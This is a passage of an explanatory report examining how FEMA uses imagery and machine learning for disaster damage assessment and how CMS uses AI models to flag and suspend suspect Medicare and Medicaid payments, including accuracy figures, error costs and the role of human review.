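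Buildings labelled "possibly damaged" are a particular problem. Cioppa and colleagues argue that this label reflects the labeller's uncertainty rather than the building's physical state, so developers should not treat it like the other categories. They cite a proposal to count such buildings as intact. That makes the training data tidier but trains the model to miss lightly damaged homes, which can harm their owners if an official relies on the result.

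### What 410,000 assessments an hour does not show

Dewberry's *Geospatial Damage Assessments* claims that machine learning let the firm perform over 410,000 automated building assessments in an hour, compared with about 100 for an analyst.

The firm also reports that it assessed over 410,000 structures in total after Ida in 2021. The hourly rate may therefore describe one run of the program over one storm. It leaves out the time to collect the images and probably the time to check the results. Esri repeats the figure, but its article is not independent confirmation because three Dewberry employees contributed to it.

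Speed also isn't evidence of accuracy, since a program that labelled every house intact would be just as fast. Assessing the tool's accuracy would require the share of damaged homes it missed, the share of its damage labels that were wrong, and how both varied by category and neighbourhood. Dewberry's account includes none of these figures. It mentions "thorough quality control" but not how many labels staff changed. If they had spent 36 seconds checking each building, the tool would have saved no time.

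Large teams can also assess damage quickly by eye. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, more than 200 FEMA analysts marked over 258,000 damage points and 100,000 downed trees. At Dewberry's old rate, marking the damage points alone would take each analyst about 13 hours. The true figure was higher because the analysts also had to view undamaged buildings, but a team that size could plausibly finish in days. Late images may be as much of an obstacle to the 72-hour aim as slow analysts.

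Software can also reduce the number of buildings that people examine. OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, a catalogue entry, describes a FEMA tool that cut the structures needing human review after Hurricane Ian from over one million to 77,000. The OECD does not vet these entries, so the numbers should be treated with caution. If they are right, more than 920,000 structures were left out of human review, and the software's output may have been the only assessment of them at that stage. This gives software a larger role than ranking buildings for an analyst who will eventually look at them all.

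### Why a new disaster can defeat an old model

Conditions in a new disaster differ from those in the past disasters used to train a model. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes changes in how damage looks from changes in the share of buildings that are damaged, although the two often occur together.

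Images from a new disaster can look different from the ones a model was trained on. If the training images showed Gulf Coast roofs torn open by wind, they included no examples of a desert suburb burned to ash. The new images may also come from a different sensor at a different angle.

When a smaller share of houses is damaged, a model's flags become less reliable, even if the damage looks the same and the model's error rates don't change. Suppose a model finds 80% of damaged houses and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. In a town of 10,000 houses where 4,000 are damaged, it flags 3,200 correctly and 300 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flagged houses that are actually damaged, is about 91%. In a town of the same size where only 200 are damaged, it flags 160 correctly and 490 wrongly, and precision falls to about 25%.

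A model may also do well in tests for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) divides images into tiles and labels a tile as damaged if it holds at least one damaged building. A tile with 50 houses is more likely to include a damaged one than a tile with two, so a model could score well by counting buildings. To check for such shortcuts, the study tries to predict the labels without any images, from the number of buildings alone or from facts such as the type of hazard and the sensor. A stricter test leaves one whole disaster out of training and uses it only for evaluation, which is closer to what FEMA would face.

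Developers can partly overcome the difficulty of using a model on a new disaster. Gençoğlu and Ekenel's changes improved an existing model by 0.8% to 5% on disasters like those in the training data, and by up to 27% on unseen disasters. These are gains over the original model and don't show how often the improved model was right. Developers can also adapt an old model to the new scene, although licences may stop them from reusing the older images. *HASTE* avoids the transfer by training a new model for each scene, but this takes an analyst's time in the first hours after the disaster. Dewberry trained its model on images from several disasters and regions to help it generalise, but it began with wind damage, and its results for Ida don't show how well the model would work in a river flood.

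### Delivery to officials

The finished assessment goes onto a dashboard that government partners can filter by disaster, county and type of building. Officials use it to decide where to send field teams, open shelters or deliver water. After Ida, Dewberry used its damage map to find large undamaged plots that could hold temporary housing near the hardest-hit areas. FEMA officials told GovCIO Media & Research that the assessments also provide a basis for more detailed inspections and may affect grant decisions.

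### What agencies used in 2025 and 2026

NOAA supplied much of the aerial imagery. Its *Emergency Response Imagery Index* lists flights for the California fires, the Midwest and Texas floods and Hurricanes Erin and Melissa in 2025, and for a winter storm in 2026. After Melissa, NOAA aircraft flew nine missions over Jamaica between 31 October and 6 November and took nearly 15,000 images, according to NOAA's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025). The images are for others to interpret, and the flights are not evidence that anyone used AI to analyze them.

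FEMA's use of AI in these two years is harder to establish. At the June 2026 briefing, Amelia Prior of the Response Geospatial Office said analysts produce the assessments by visually comparing images from before and after the disaster. They add building outlines, hazard data, news and social media, and reports from search teams. FEMA can call on more than 250 trained volunteers, including members of the Civil Air Patrol and the Coast Guard Auxiliary. The published notes mention no automated classification. FEMA officials told GovCIO Media & Research that the agency uses machine learning to extract features from imagery, but did not link this to a particular disaster. FEMA's inventory entries, again not considered here, might settle the matter.

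For several disasters in 2026, FEMA also asked PhotoMappers for photographs taken on the ground. The project's volunteers find pictures on social media and work out where the photographer stood. According to GISCorps' *2026 PhotoMappers* (2026), volunteers mapped 815 photographs in the five US activations that FEMA requested from July to October, including those for Typhoon Bavi in the Pacific and Hurricane Isaias on the Gulf Coast. Organisers checked each location and added a preliminary damage score where they could.

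The volunteers had been most useful in April, when cloud after Typhoon Sinlaku prevented immediate satellite and aerial assessments of the Northern Mariana Islands. They located 184 photographs in five days. When Bavi struck the same islands in July, the volunteers had to compare every picture with those from April to avoid counting a roof that Sinlaku had torn off as new damage. A program that relied on "before" images from earlier than April would have made that mistake.

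## How accurate are these damage estimates, and which aid decisions rest on them?

Damage models can sort buildings by damage much better than chance, even after types of disaster missing from their training data, but they still put many buildings in the wrong category. The harm from a wrong label depends on how officials use it. The error may send a relief team to the wrong street first or affect whether an inspector visits a family's home.

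### A drone system after two hurricanes

A Florida state task force flew drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran an AI model on some of the images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first use of an AI system to assess building damage from drone images in a federally declared disaster. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts at the scene could reasonably send or examine.

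To build the dataset, 130 people labelled 21,716 buildings in drone images of ten earlier disasters. They used the Joint Damage Scale, whose developers had consulted FEMA and other federal agencies. The researchers trained eight models on 17,624 of the labels and tested them on the other 4,092, which came from disasters the models had not seen. The training images covered four hurricanes, a volcanic eruption and an apartment block collapse, and the test images covered two other hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak.

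The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.511, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the buildings in a category that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the model's F1 scores for its five classes, counting each class equally however few buildings it contains. It is not the percentage of buildings labelled correctly, and it does not show which mistakes the model makes. Suppose one model finds 60% of the destroyed houses, and 45% of its "destroyed" labels are right. Another finds 90% of them, but only 36% of its labels are right. Both have an F1 of about 0.51 for that class. A search team would want the second model because it misses fewer destroyed houses, while an agency paying grants based on the label would want the first because a larger share of its "destroyed" labels are right.

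The score of 0.511 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the test disasters to choose the best of the eight models. The lowest score was 0.119, which is worse than guessing. An agency therefore can't assume that a model will work well on a new disaster just because it is modern.

The chosen model assessed 222 buildings in Suwannee County after Hurricane Debby and 193 in Lafayette and Taylor counties after Hurricane Helene. The 415 assessments took about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. Members of the research team ran the model remotely and inspected all the results before passing them to state and local emergency managers in Florida. Pennsylvania's emergency management agency also asked the team to run the model on crewed-aircraft photographs of flooding from Debby's remnants. The researchers do not list FEMA among the recipients, so the case does not show how federal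 officials use the technology.

They also did not measure how many of the 415 labels were right or whether any label changed a decision. The test score is the best guide to the model's accuracy in the field, but it may be too high because field conditions were worse than test conditions.

The team later trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, nine expected to use it in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 answered "maybe" and one answered "no". The practitioners mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit their existing ways of working, and only one question concerned how the team had evaluated the model. The researchers concluded that the field needs new measures of success based on how fast and how well managers make decisions. Such measures would be useful, but it is worrying that potential users showed so little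 interest in how often the model is wrong.

### Four problems in the field

In *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (2025), Manzini, Perali and colleagues describe four problems that delayed, degraded or prevented the delivery of results.

The most serious problem was image resolution. A pixel covered 1.65 centimetres of ground in the sharpest images and 25.3 centimetres in the coarsest. The coarse images came from Dekle Beach, a coastal community hit by Helene, where the drone team had shrunk the files to send them faster. The researchers judged the model's results there invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the labels changed.

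The second problem was that the existing building outlines the model relies on did not line up with the photographs at Dekle Beach. The researchers moved 46 outlines by hand, and this correction changed 39.1% of the model's labels.

The two percentages match 38 and 18 buildings out of 46, so they seem to describe one small settlement. They measure disagreement between two runs of the model rather than error, although the researchers describe the 39.1% as a loss of performance in their paper on the deployment. But when two runs give a house different labels, at least one label must be wrong, so if 38 of the 46 labels differed, at least one of the runs mislabelled 19 or more houses.

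The total of 415 assessed buildings appears to include those in Dekle Beach, in Taylor County. If so, emergency managers received results for at most about 369 buildings.

Poor connectivity caused the longest delays. In every case, about a day passed between the flight and the arrival of the images at the computers running the model, because field teams had limited satellite and mobile links and other work took priority over sending images. In one case someone delivered the image map to emergency managers in person, and the researchers could not run the model until the drone teams had left. Whether the software takes 18 minutes or two hours makes little difference when the images take a day to arrive. The researchers believe that running the model beside the drone team could allow decisions at least a day earlier, but they haven't shown this in practice.

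The last problem was the format of the results. The team first supplied files for mapping software, but one operations centre had a single mapping specialist, who soon had too much to do. After Debby, the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which managers could read on any computer. However, a list of addresses with damage ratings looks more like an inspection record than a coloured map does, and a later reader could mistake it for one.

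### Satellite, drone and ground labels

The test score of 0.511 measures agreement with labels that people assigned based on drone images. Someone with a different view of the same house might have assigned a different label.

Drone images usually show 2 to 5 centimetres of ground per pixel, and satellite images 30 to 50 centimetres. Manzini and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people's labels from the two kinds of image followed significantly different distributions. Shrinking drone images to satellite resolution does not remove the difference, so they consider it inappropriate to train a model on one source and use it on the other. The earlier work also found that labels from images were inconsistent with assessments made on the ground. Manzini and colleagues want the agreement between aerial and ground labels to be measured, and the model adjusted accordingly, before practitioners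 trust it.

Satellite models have a longer research record. The first competition using the xBD benchmark drew more than 2,000 submissions, but those scores are now mainly of historical interest, and few of the designs seem to have been put into use. Manzini and colleagues found only two formally documented uses of satellite damage models in disaster response, after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and the 2023 tornado at Rolling Fork, Mississippi. They think there were probably others. FEMA's tool for Hurricane Ian, described in the OECD catalogue, may be one of them.

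The 2026 satellite studies described earlier, such as Gençoğlu and Ekenel's, mostly report gains over an older model. The drone result is easier to interpret because it comes with a random-guessing baseline and a test on four disasters the model hadn't seen. It isn't a direct measure of satellite accuracy, though, because the drone model had far more detailed images.

### Which decisions use the estimates?

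Before any damage is estimated, FEMA's remote sensing coordinator and partner agencies hold calls after a disaster to agree which areas to photograph first, according to NAPSG Foundation. Houses outside those areas have to wait for an assessment, however accurate the software is.

The evidence that images are used to direct search teams comes mainly from FEMA officials, who described the practice to GovCIO Media & Research. In slides posted by North Carolina's technology department, FEMA also presents maps, hazard models and before-and-after images as ways to set priorities and allocate resources. Search teams can also supply damage information. When they are not busy saving lives, they can rate the damage to buildings, and officials can add these ratings to the damage survey. According to FEMA's 2025 survey guide, these ratings may come without a photograph.

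There is less evidence that damage estimates guide where FEMA puts its recovery centres, the offices where survivors can apply for aid in person. According to GAO, FEMA set up nearly 260 of them after Helene, Milton, the Los Angeles fires and the Texas floods. In its federal data catalogue entry, FEMA describes its geospatial assessments as a help to "expedited recovery planning". That could include choosing sites for the centres, but it does not prove that anyone has used a damage map to choose one.

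Under the survey guide, which is still marked as a draft, teams can support a declaration request with photographs from aircraft, drones and satellites. The guide reserves door-to-door visits for cases where other methods are insufficient, which may include floods and earthquakes.

A poor damage count could affect whether a state requests household aid, as well as what FEMA recommends. To help states judge their chances, FEMA publishes past approval rates for each range of a ratio that rises with the estimated cost of that aid. An undercount lowers the ratio and could persuade a state not to request aid. The published rates could also discourage requests, because they come from 2008 to 2016 and GAO found that data from 2020 to 2023 would raise them in every range.

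FEMA officials have also told GovCIO Media & Research that the agency has used imagery to speed up aid to households. Visit DeSoto's *FEMA home inspections may be needed for applicants*, a local notice from the COVID-19 pandemic, states that FEMA was combining home visits with satellite images, aerial photographs, flood data and reports from search teams to reach households sooner.

### Has imagery ever replaced an inspection?

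As early as 2005, FEMA planned to give aid to eligible applicants based on damage shown in satellite images, without inspections, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2005). After Hurricane Katrina, inspectors could not reach some parts of Louisiana, and many residents had left for Texas. The images showed how deep the water was in an area and the condition of individual homes. FEMA had also inspected more than 200 locations within the mapped areas in person.

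Later guidance still allowed "geospatial inspections." *Steps Toward Recovery*, an undated fact sheet on the inspection process, provides for them to verify losses where an area is inaccessible or too dangerous for a full visit. During the pandemic, SBP (2020) told applicants that if they reported their home as uninhabitable, or were unsure whether it was, they would get a phone call from an inspector, a geospatial inspection, or both.

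The Los Angeles fires are the clearest recent case. In a January fact sheet, FEMA (2025) said that its geographic information system (GIS), the software that holds its maps and location data, already showed some homes as destroyed, so it had "the information to prove a total loss". For these homes, an inspector would call the applicant, verify identity, occupancy and ownership by video or at a neutral meeting place, and then record the damage. The household would get a traditional inspection only if it asked for one. If the GIS did not show the home as destroyed, an inspector would arrange a visit. A household whose home nobody could safely reach could be considered for temporary aid in the meantime.

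FEMA (2025) gave a slightly broader version in February, saying that an inaccessible home might not need an in-person visit either. The remote interview also covered insurance, household members and a room-by-room description of the home.

FEMA used remote data to determine how badly some Los Angeles homes were damaged, and a person checked whether the applicant otherwise qualified. For an uninsured owner whose documents were in order, the damage finding may have been the only point in doubt, so the data could in practice have decided the case. FEMA did not explain in either fact sheet how its system identified destroyed houses. The information could have come from aerial images, software that classified them, crews on the ground, or some combination. FEMA's entries in the AI inventory, which are not considered here, might show whether AI was involved.

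None of these documents shows that imagery alone has determined a household's eligibility. The Katrina plan came closest, but the report describes what FEMA intended to do, not what it did. None of the documents describes a household losing aid because an image showed no damage.

FEMA has replaced some inspections with evidence weaker than a photograph. In its undated notice *Desktop and Streamlined Inspections in Florida*, FEMA invited some residents to rate their own wind and flood damage by text message or phone. These ratings determined the size of the grant, and FEMA sent an inspector if a resident reported a destroyed home. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the destroyed homes were the ones that could go without a visit. The Florida method needed no AI, yet it left inspectors less to decide than the Los Angeles method did.

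### What an error costs

| Use of the estimate | Cost of missing a damaged house | Cost of marking an intact house as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Sending search or relief teams | Help arrives later, which can be fatal if someone is trapped | A wasted trip while others wait |
| Siting recovery centres | Residents travel further to get help | A centre opens where fewer people need it |
| Supporting a declaration | A lower count and a weaker request for aid | An inflated count, unless reviewers catch it |
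| Speeding household aid | The household waits for an ordinary inspection | A quick payment that may be improper |
| Replacing a home inspection | A visit if the agency still sends someone, or a refusal if it does not | Money for a loss that did not happen |

A model can count damaged homes correctly while mislabelling many of them, because its errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose a storm damages 1,000 of a town's 10,000 houses, and a model finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 200 intact ones. Its total of 1,000 is correct, although it has mislabelled 400 houses. An official could safely use that total to prepare a declaration request. But if the agency inspected only the houses it flagged, 200 households with damage would get no visit.

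Errors in damage estimates are less likely to cancel out after a flood. Overhead images miss far more flood damage than they falsely indicate, so the total estimate will probably be too low unless flood-depth models account for the missed damage.

Joint survey teams begin with the most severely damaged properties, according to the Urban Institute's *Problems with damage assessments can keep disaster victims from receiving the help they need*. A street that looks intact on the first map may therefore come last, even if its ground floors are full of mud.

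The Los Angeles rule handled these risks sensibly. A destroyed home that the GIS data missed went back to the normal process, so the mistake caused a delay. A standing home wrongly marked as destroyed could have led to an overpayment, but the inspector still had to speak to the applicant, and an honest applicant would presumably have said that the home was still standing. The same data would be much more dangerous if FEMA used the absence of visible damage as a reason not to inspect.

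### Faster triage and hidden damage

The case for triage is strongest after the largest disasters. Households sent FEMA about 2.6 million applications after Helene and Milton. In November 2021, the latest date with figures in GAO's 2022 audit of housing inspections, FEMA had 100 inspectors of its own and about 4,750 on contract. If every applicant had needed a visit, each inspector in a workforce of that size would have had to make about 535. Many applicants did not need one, but the workload would still have been heavy. Contractors must also submit a proposal for each disaster before they start, so FEMA's own small team works alone at first. A map that identifies total losses can spare inspectors from visiting those houses and keep them out of dangerous areas.

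The risk to homes with hidden damage is also well documented. FEMA once used applicants' own damage ratings to decide who got an inspection. GAO found that 43% of the applicants who rated their damage as minor between January 2018 and November 2021 had damage that qualified for aid. These people had presumably seen the inside of their homes and still misjudged the damage. A program that uses only images of the roof has less information. GAO's figure shows that a plausible sorting rule can leave out many eligible households, though it does not measure the error rate of any image model.

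If FEMA's tool misclassified even 1% of the structures it left out of human review after Hurricane Ian, that would be more than 9,000 buildings, based on the OECD catalogue's figures.

A damage category may also lead to a smaller grant than a full inspection would. In April 2020, FEMA told inspectors to stop listing each damaged item and instead estimate the overall level of damage from a few indicators, such as the height of floodwater in the home. GAO found that average awards were 35% lower under the new method and that FEMA had not checked whether the method was accurate. The lower average does not prove that FEMA underpaid people, because the disasters before and after the change differed. But an image model also produces an overall damage level rather than a list of repairs, so an award based on its output would carry the same untested risk of underpayment and would also omit any damage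 the camera missed.

Since September 2021, FEMA has required inspections for applicants seeking housing aid. GAO wants evidence before FEMA returns to self-assessments, and any rule that used images to decide who gets a visit would need the same evidence.

Requiring households to request their own inspections also works only if they can reach FEMA. After Helene, Milton and the Texas floods, callers to its helpline faced long waits, and GAO reported in April 2026 that many could not get through to anyone when they tried to apply.

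## How does Medicare use AI to stop suspect payments?

CMS, which runs Medicare, uses software to decide which payments to hold back, whereas FEMA mostly uses its damage estimates to decide where help should go first. CMS's models compare claims with past billing and flag providers whose patterns look suspicious, and staff then decide whether to stop payment. Fixed rules deny some claims with no person involved, but officials say people make every decision to suspend a provider's payments or revoke its enrolment, which ends its right to bill Medicare. The evidence for this is mostly the officials' own statements, and it shows little about how long staff spend on each case.

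### Why CMS wants to stop payments first

When Medicare pays claims first and tries to recover improper payments later, an approach known as "pay and chase", a provider may have spent the money or disappeared by the time CMS asks for it back, according to *Crushing Fraud*, CMS's annual report for 2025. The year-end dashboard version of the report shows that fraud contractors identified $2.6 billion in overpayments that year. CMS collected $371 million through reviews after payment, equal to about 14% of that sum. The two figures may not cover the same debts, but the gap helps explain why CMS prefers to act earlier.

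CMS calls the newer approach "stop and caught". GAO's *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026) reports CMS's estimate that it prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Revoking or deactivating providers' billing rights accounts for $8 billion and suspensions for $2.6 billion. Automated denials and manual reviews before payment together account for $159 million, just over 1% of the total. The two largest amounts are projections of payments CMS believes it avoided, so they don't measure how often CMS was right.

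There are no estimates of how much Medicare loses to fraud, according to *Medicare Program Integrity* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organisation. CMS does estimate improper payments, many of which involve no dishonesty. Its estimates were $63 billion for Medicare in 2026 and $37.4 billion for Medicaid in 2025. Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of CMS's Center for Program Integrity, put the fraud her office still needs to capture at $100 billion, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now* (2026). The two estimates add up to about that amount, so she may have been thinking of improper payments.

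### What happens to a claim

Providers submit 4 to 5 million claims a day, far more than Iwugo's roughly 500 staff could read. Every claim first goes through "edits", automated rules that deny it for reasons such as missing information or billing for two services that Medicare does not pay for together. In 2025 the edits denied nearly 1.2 million items or services worth over $200 million, or about $170 each. This is the clearest case in Medicare of software deciding by itself. The edits apply fixed payment requirements and don't predict fraud. A provider who thinks a denial is wrong has to contest it.

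Clinicians and coders review less than 1% of claims by hand before payment. They read the patient's medical records and judge whether the service was reasonable and necessary, which GAO says is the only way to identify many improper claims. CMS can also order a review of every claim from a provider it suspects.

The Fraud Prevention System looks for patterns across many claims. Iwugo said it ran about 250 models a day in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CMS and Student Aid Officials Detail Efforts to Stop Fraud Before Payment* reports that Bethany Messick, a deputy director in the same centre, put the number at over 300 by November. Some models detect sudden increases in billing for medical equipment, home health care or laboratory tests. Others compare a provider with peers in the same specialty or area, according to Mondaq's *How Medicare Fraud Is Detected And Why It Still Goes Undetected*, a law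 firm's summary of GAO's work.

Suppose a supplier normally bills for 50 catheters a month and then bills for 5,000. Each claim may carry a real patient's Medicare number and a doctor's order, so a person reading one claim might see nothing wrong. The problem appears only when a model adds up the claims and compares the total with the supplier's history. A new supplier has no history, but a model could still flag it by comparing it with its peers. Both comparisons could also flag an honest supplier that has just taken over a competitor's customers, so someone needs to investigate the reason for a spike.

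In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for over $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS told GAO that it had identified the scheme early and that its payment suspensions had stopped over 99% of the money. But CMS did not tell the private insurers and state Medicaid agencies that cover patients' share of the cost. Representatives of private plans estimated that the plans may have paid tens of millions of dollars on these claims. State agencies paid at least $196,000. CMS began sharing information on suspensions with these payers in December 2025.

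It is harder to tell how well the system covers other kinds of fraud. *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) describes a later GAO audit, from November 2026, which found that CMS's main process for ranking weaknesses in Medicare does not examine whether controls such as the Fraud Prevention System suit the risks they target. The process also scores the likelihood of improper payments, not of fraud. CMS's framework for assessing Medicare's risks has been in draft since January 2022, and in July 2026 CMS could not show GAO that it had completed any of the assessments begun under that framework. HHS accepted three of GAO's four recommendations but refused to add full fraud risk assessments to the process.

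### From a flag to an investigation

A flag from the Fraud Prevention System is a lead for investigators. CMS pays five regional contractors a combined average of $137 million a year to follow up such leads, along with complaints and tips from law enforcement. The contractors sort the leads and open a case if they suspect fraud. They may then interview patients and staff, visit the provider and examine its claims by hand. They can recommend a suspension or revocation, but CMS decides whether to impose one. If they find evidence of fraud, they refer it to HHS's inspector general.

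In 2025 CMS investigated 7,701 Medicare providers and suppliers for potential fraud and imposed 537 payment suspensions. Law enforcement accepted 372 referrals from CMS. Brandt testified that CMS sent that number, but the annual report counts only accepted referrals, so CMS may have sent more.

Messick said that AI tools also help staff after a flag is raised, when they organise data, assess whether the flag might be a false positive, and prepare documents for human review. She said subject experts remain responsible for decisions. The tools can save investigators time, but they make the review less independent if they rely on the same data and assumptions as the models that raised the flag.

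### The war room

The Fraud Defense Operations Center, which CMS also calls the Fraud War Room, handles the highest-risk cases. CMS set it up in March 2025. Before then, according to Iwugo, the agency by default refused to take any action that carried legal risk. CMS now weighs that risk against the money the action might save, a change she described as a "much longer leash". More suspensions could therefore reflect a greater willingness to suspend as well as better detection.

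The team meets for three hours twice a week and makes "immediate decisions" about which payments should go out. Brandt told Nextgov/FCW (*CMS seeks to expand tech-driven fight against Medicaid fraud*) that a doctor or other clinician reviews what the AI has flagged and judges whether the billing makes sense.

If the team kept this schedule from the beginning of March, it met for about 260 hours in 2025. It suspended 249 providers in that time, about one per hour of meetings, and must have spent some of those hours on cases in which it decided not to act. Staff presumably prepared each case in advance, so the total time spent on each was longer. CMS's annual report does not give the time between a flag and a suspension, or the length of a typical suspension, although both matter greatly to a clinic with wages to pay.

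### What happened to the 249 suspended providers?

The war room's suspensions in 2025 covered over $1.8 billion in payments. CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of the 249 suspended providers and suppliers, or 51%. The annual report does not give the outcome for the other 122. Some were probably still under investigation at the end of the year, especially any suspended only weeks earlier. CMS may have cleared others and released their money, and some may have stopped billing.

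Without those outcomes, the 51% is weak evidence of how often the war room was right. If CMS cleared all 122, almost half of the suspensions affected providers that it later allowed to continue. If it was still investigating all 122, it had not yet cleared any of them. In March 2026 CMS published a list of revoked enrolments, but that list would not include providers it had cleared.

Brandt testified that CMS suspended a total of $5.7 billion in payments in 2025, but in the annual report this is the amount on hold at the end of the year. It may include money that CMS had been holding since before 2025. Suspended money is also not yet saved, because CMS may still have to pay it to providers that it clears.

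### More suspensions and smaller sums in 2026

CMS imposed suspensions much faster in early 2026 than in 2025. Its *Crushing Fraud Q1 2026* (2026) lists 327 suspended providers and suppliers in the first three months, compared with 537 suspensions in all of 2025. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS touts blocking $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments* (2026) reports the war room's own results up to late August.

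| Suspensions | Providers and suppliers | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| War room, March to December 2025 | 249 | over $1.8 billion | about $7.2 million |
| All of CMS, January to March 2026 | 327 | $187 million | about $570,000 |
| War room, January to late August 2026 | 267 | over $371 million | about $1.4 million |

The war room suspended fewer providers in eight months of 2026 than all of CMS suspended in three months. Other staff must therefore have handled many of the suspensions, and the meetings that officials describe do not show how carefully CMS reviewed those cases.

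The smaller averages have several possible explanations. CMS may now be acting before a suspect provider has billed much, which is the purpose of stopping payment first. It may have caught the largest schemes in 2025, or it may be suspending providers on weaker evidence. The type of provider also changed. Over 200 of the suspensions in early 2026 were of hospices and home health agencies in California.

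By July, CMS had suspended 808 home health and hospice providers nationwide, according to *Medicare's new approach to halting fraud is paying off* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by Brandt and Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS. Oz and Brandt wrote that when providers challenged the suspensions, "investigations upheld 80% of decisions". About one challenge in five therefore succeeded, at least in part. They did not say how many providers had challenged a suspension or who reviewed the challenges. An honest provider may also have lacked the money or legal help to challenge a suspension.

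In a campaign that used AI to analyse claims, CMS investigated 600 laboratories and suspended payments to 185 of them, stopping over $500 million. It did not suspend payments to the other 415, so an investigation does not automatically stop a provider's payments.

In the first quarter of 2026, CMS revoked 1,413 enrolments, 40% more than in the same period of 2025. Law enforcement accepted 62 referrals covering $635 million in billing.

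### Medicaid and the screening of state audits

CMS opened a second war room, this one for Medicaid, in April 2026. States pay Medicaid providers, so the federal team depends more on others to act. According to CMS's *Medicaid Fraud War Room* (2026), CMS leads the work and uses data analytics to identify the riskiest providers. HHS's inspector general investigates and can exclude a provider from federal health programmes, and CMS helps states suspend payments faster. A White House task force led by Vice President JD Vance sets goals.

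CMS gives the example of a laboratory that billed repeatedly for a genetic test that a patient needs only once in a lifetime. In 2025, the laboratory received $4.5 million for repeat tests on 520 patients, or about $8,700 per patient. Software could find this pattern simply by counting tests per patient. Reviewers then found falsified medical records, and the state immediately stopped paying.

Through September, the Medicaid war room had blocked $342 million and issued 124 notices of intended exclusion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Brandt* (2026). CMS and Oracle have also tested AI on Medicaid claims in Indiana, and CMS is working on pilots with five more states. In autumn 2026 HHS gave CMS the power to exclude providers itself, and Brandt expects suspensions to quadruple within six months. If CMS does not add reviewers at the same rate, each case will get less attention.

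In May 2026, HHS announced a separate plan to use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse the yearly audits that states, universities, non-profits and other recipients of federal money must file, according to the Associated Press' *The Trump administration expands its use of AI* (2026). The project, called Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight, covers at least five years of audits from all 50 states. HHS can withhold payments or end grants if recipients fail to file audits or fix the problems in them, and it plans to extend its oversight to Medicare, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS launches AI-powered audit crackdown on states, grantees*.

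When reporters asked Gustav Chiarello, the HHS official in charge, about safeguards against mistakes by the AI, he replied that his staff were evaluating public reports and not uncovering new information. But a chatbot can misread public documents too. For example, its summary could list a problem as unresolved even though an auditor noted that the state had already fixed it. The administration has also admitted to the Associated Press that it made a major mistake in data it used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York, though the report does not link that mistake to AI.

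### CRUSH and the move to the front door

CMS can also stop payments by keeping a suspect provider out of Medicare. It uses what Brandt calls a "Netflix-type algorithm" to compare new applicants with existing providers and identify applicants who may be high-risk. In February 2026 she said the system flags applicants for monitoring but does not block them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Kim Brandt* (2026). CMS watches flagged providers for six months and has removed about 67% of them for noncompliance.

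That share is high, but it also reflects CMS's closer monitoring of flagged providers, which makes it more likely to find their violations. To find out how much the algorithm adds, CMS would need to monitor a random group of unflagged new providers equally closely and compare the two removal rates.

CMS wants broader powers to keep providers out of its programs. On 25 February 2026 it announced a request for information called Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare, or CRUSH. The same day, it also imposed a six-month freeze on new Medicare enrolments for some medical equipment suppliers and withheld $259.5 million in Medicaid money from Minnesota, according to Medical Economics' *CMS launches three-pronged plan to CRUSH health care fraud* (2026). The request covered over a dozen subjects, including identity checks on owners, laboratory fraud and the use of AI to choose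 billing codes. CMS received over 500 comments during the 30-day comment period.

The proposed rule followed on 16 November 2026. CMS estimates that it would save nearly $90 billion over ten years and cost about $379 million, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The main changes include:

- CMS could deny or revoke enrolment if it cannot confirm an owner's identity or location, or if it finds that an owner or manager poses an "undue risk".
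- Providers would have 30 days to report any change in their enrolment details.
- The private plans that run Medicare Advantage, the alternative to traditional Medicare, would have to report suspected fraud to CMS.
- States could suspend Medicaid payments on the strength of a federal agency's fraud finding, including one by CMS.

These provisions mainly change legal powers, but they would also increase the effect of CMS's risk findings. Legal 500's *CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule Builds On New Exclusion And Enrollment Authorities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the rule would remove almost every factor that now limits CMS's discretion to deny or revoke enrolment. A software flag could prompt CMS to look at a provider, CMS could find that fraud is credible, and a state could suspend Medicaid payments without its own investigation. Each official might reasonably assume that another had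 examined the evidence.

Industry groups support action against fraud but want CMS to target it better. The main nursing home association asked for a quick way to correct honest mistakes, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Homes Face Enrollment Hurdles, Tighter Deadlines Under CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). LeadingAge, a group for non-profit providers of care for older people, objected to a "broad-brush approach". Before the rule came out, the National Alliance for Care at Home urged CMS to distinguish fraud from unintentional errors. The distinction matters for software because late paperwork and deliberate concealment can look the same in an enrolment database.

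### WISeR: approval before treatment

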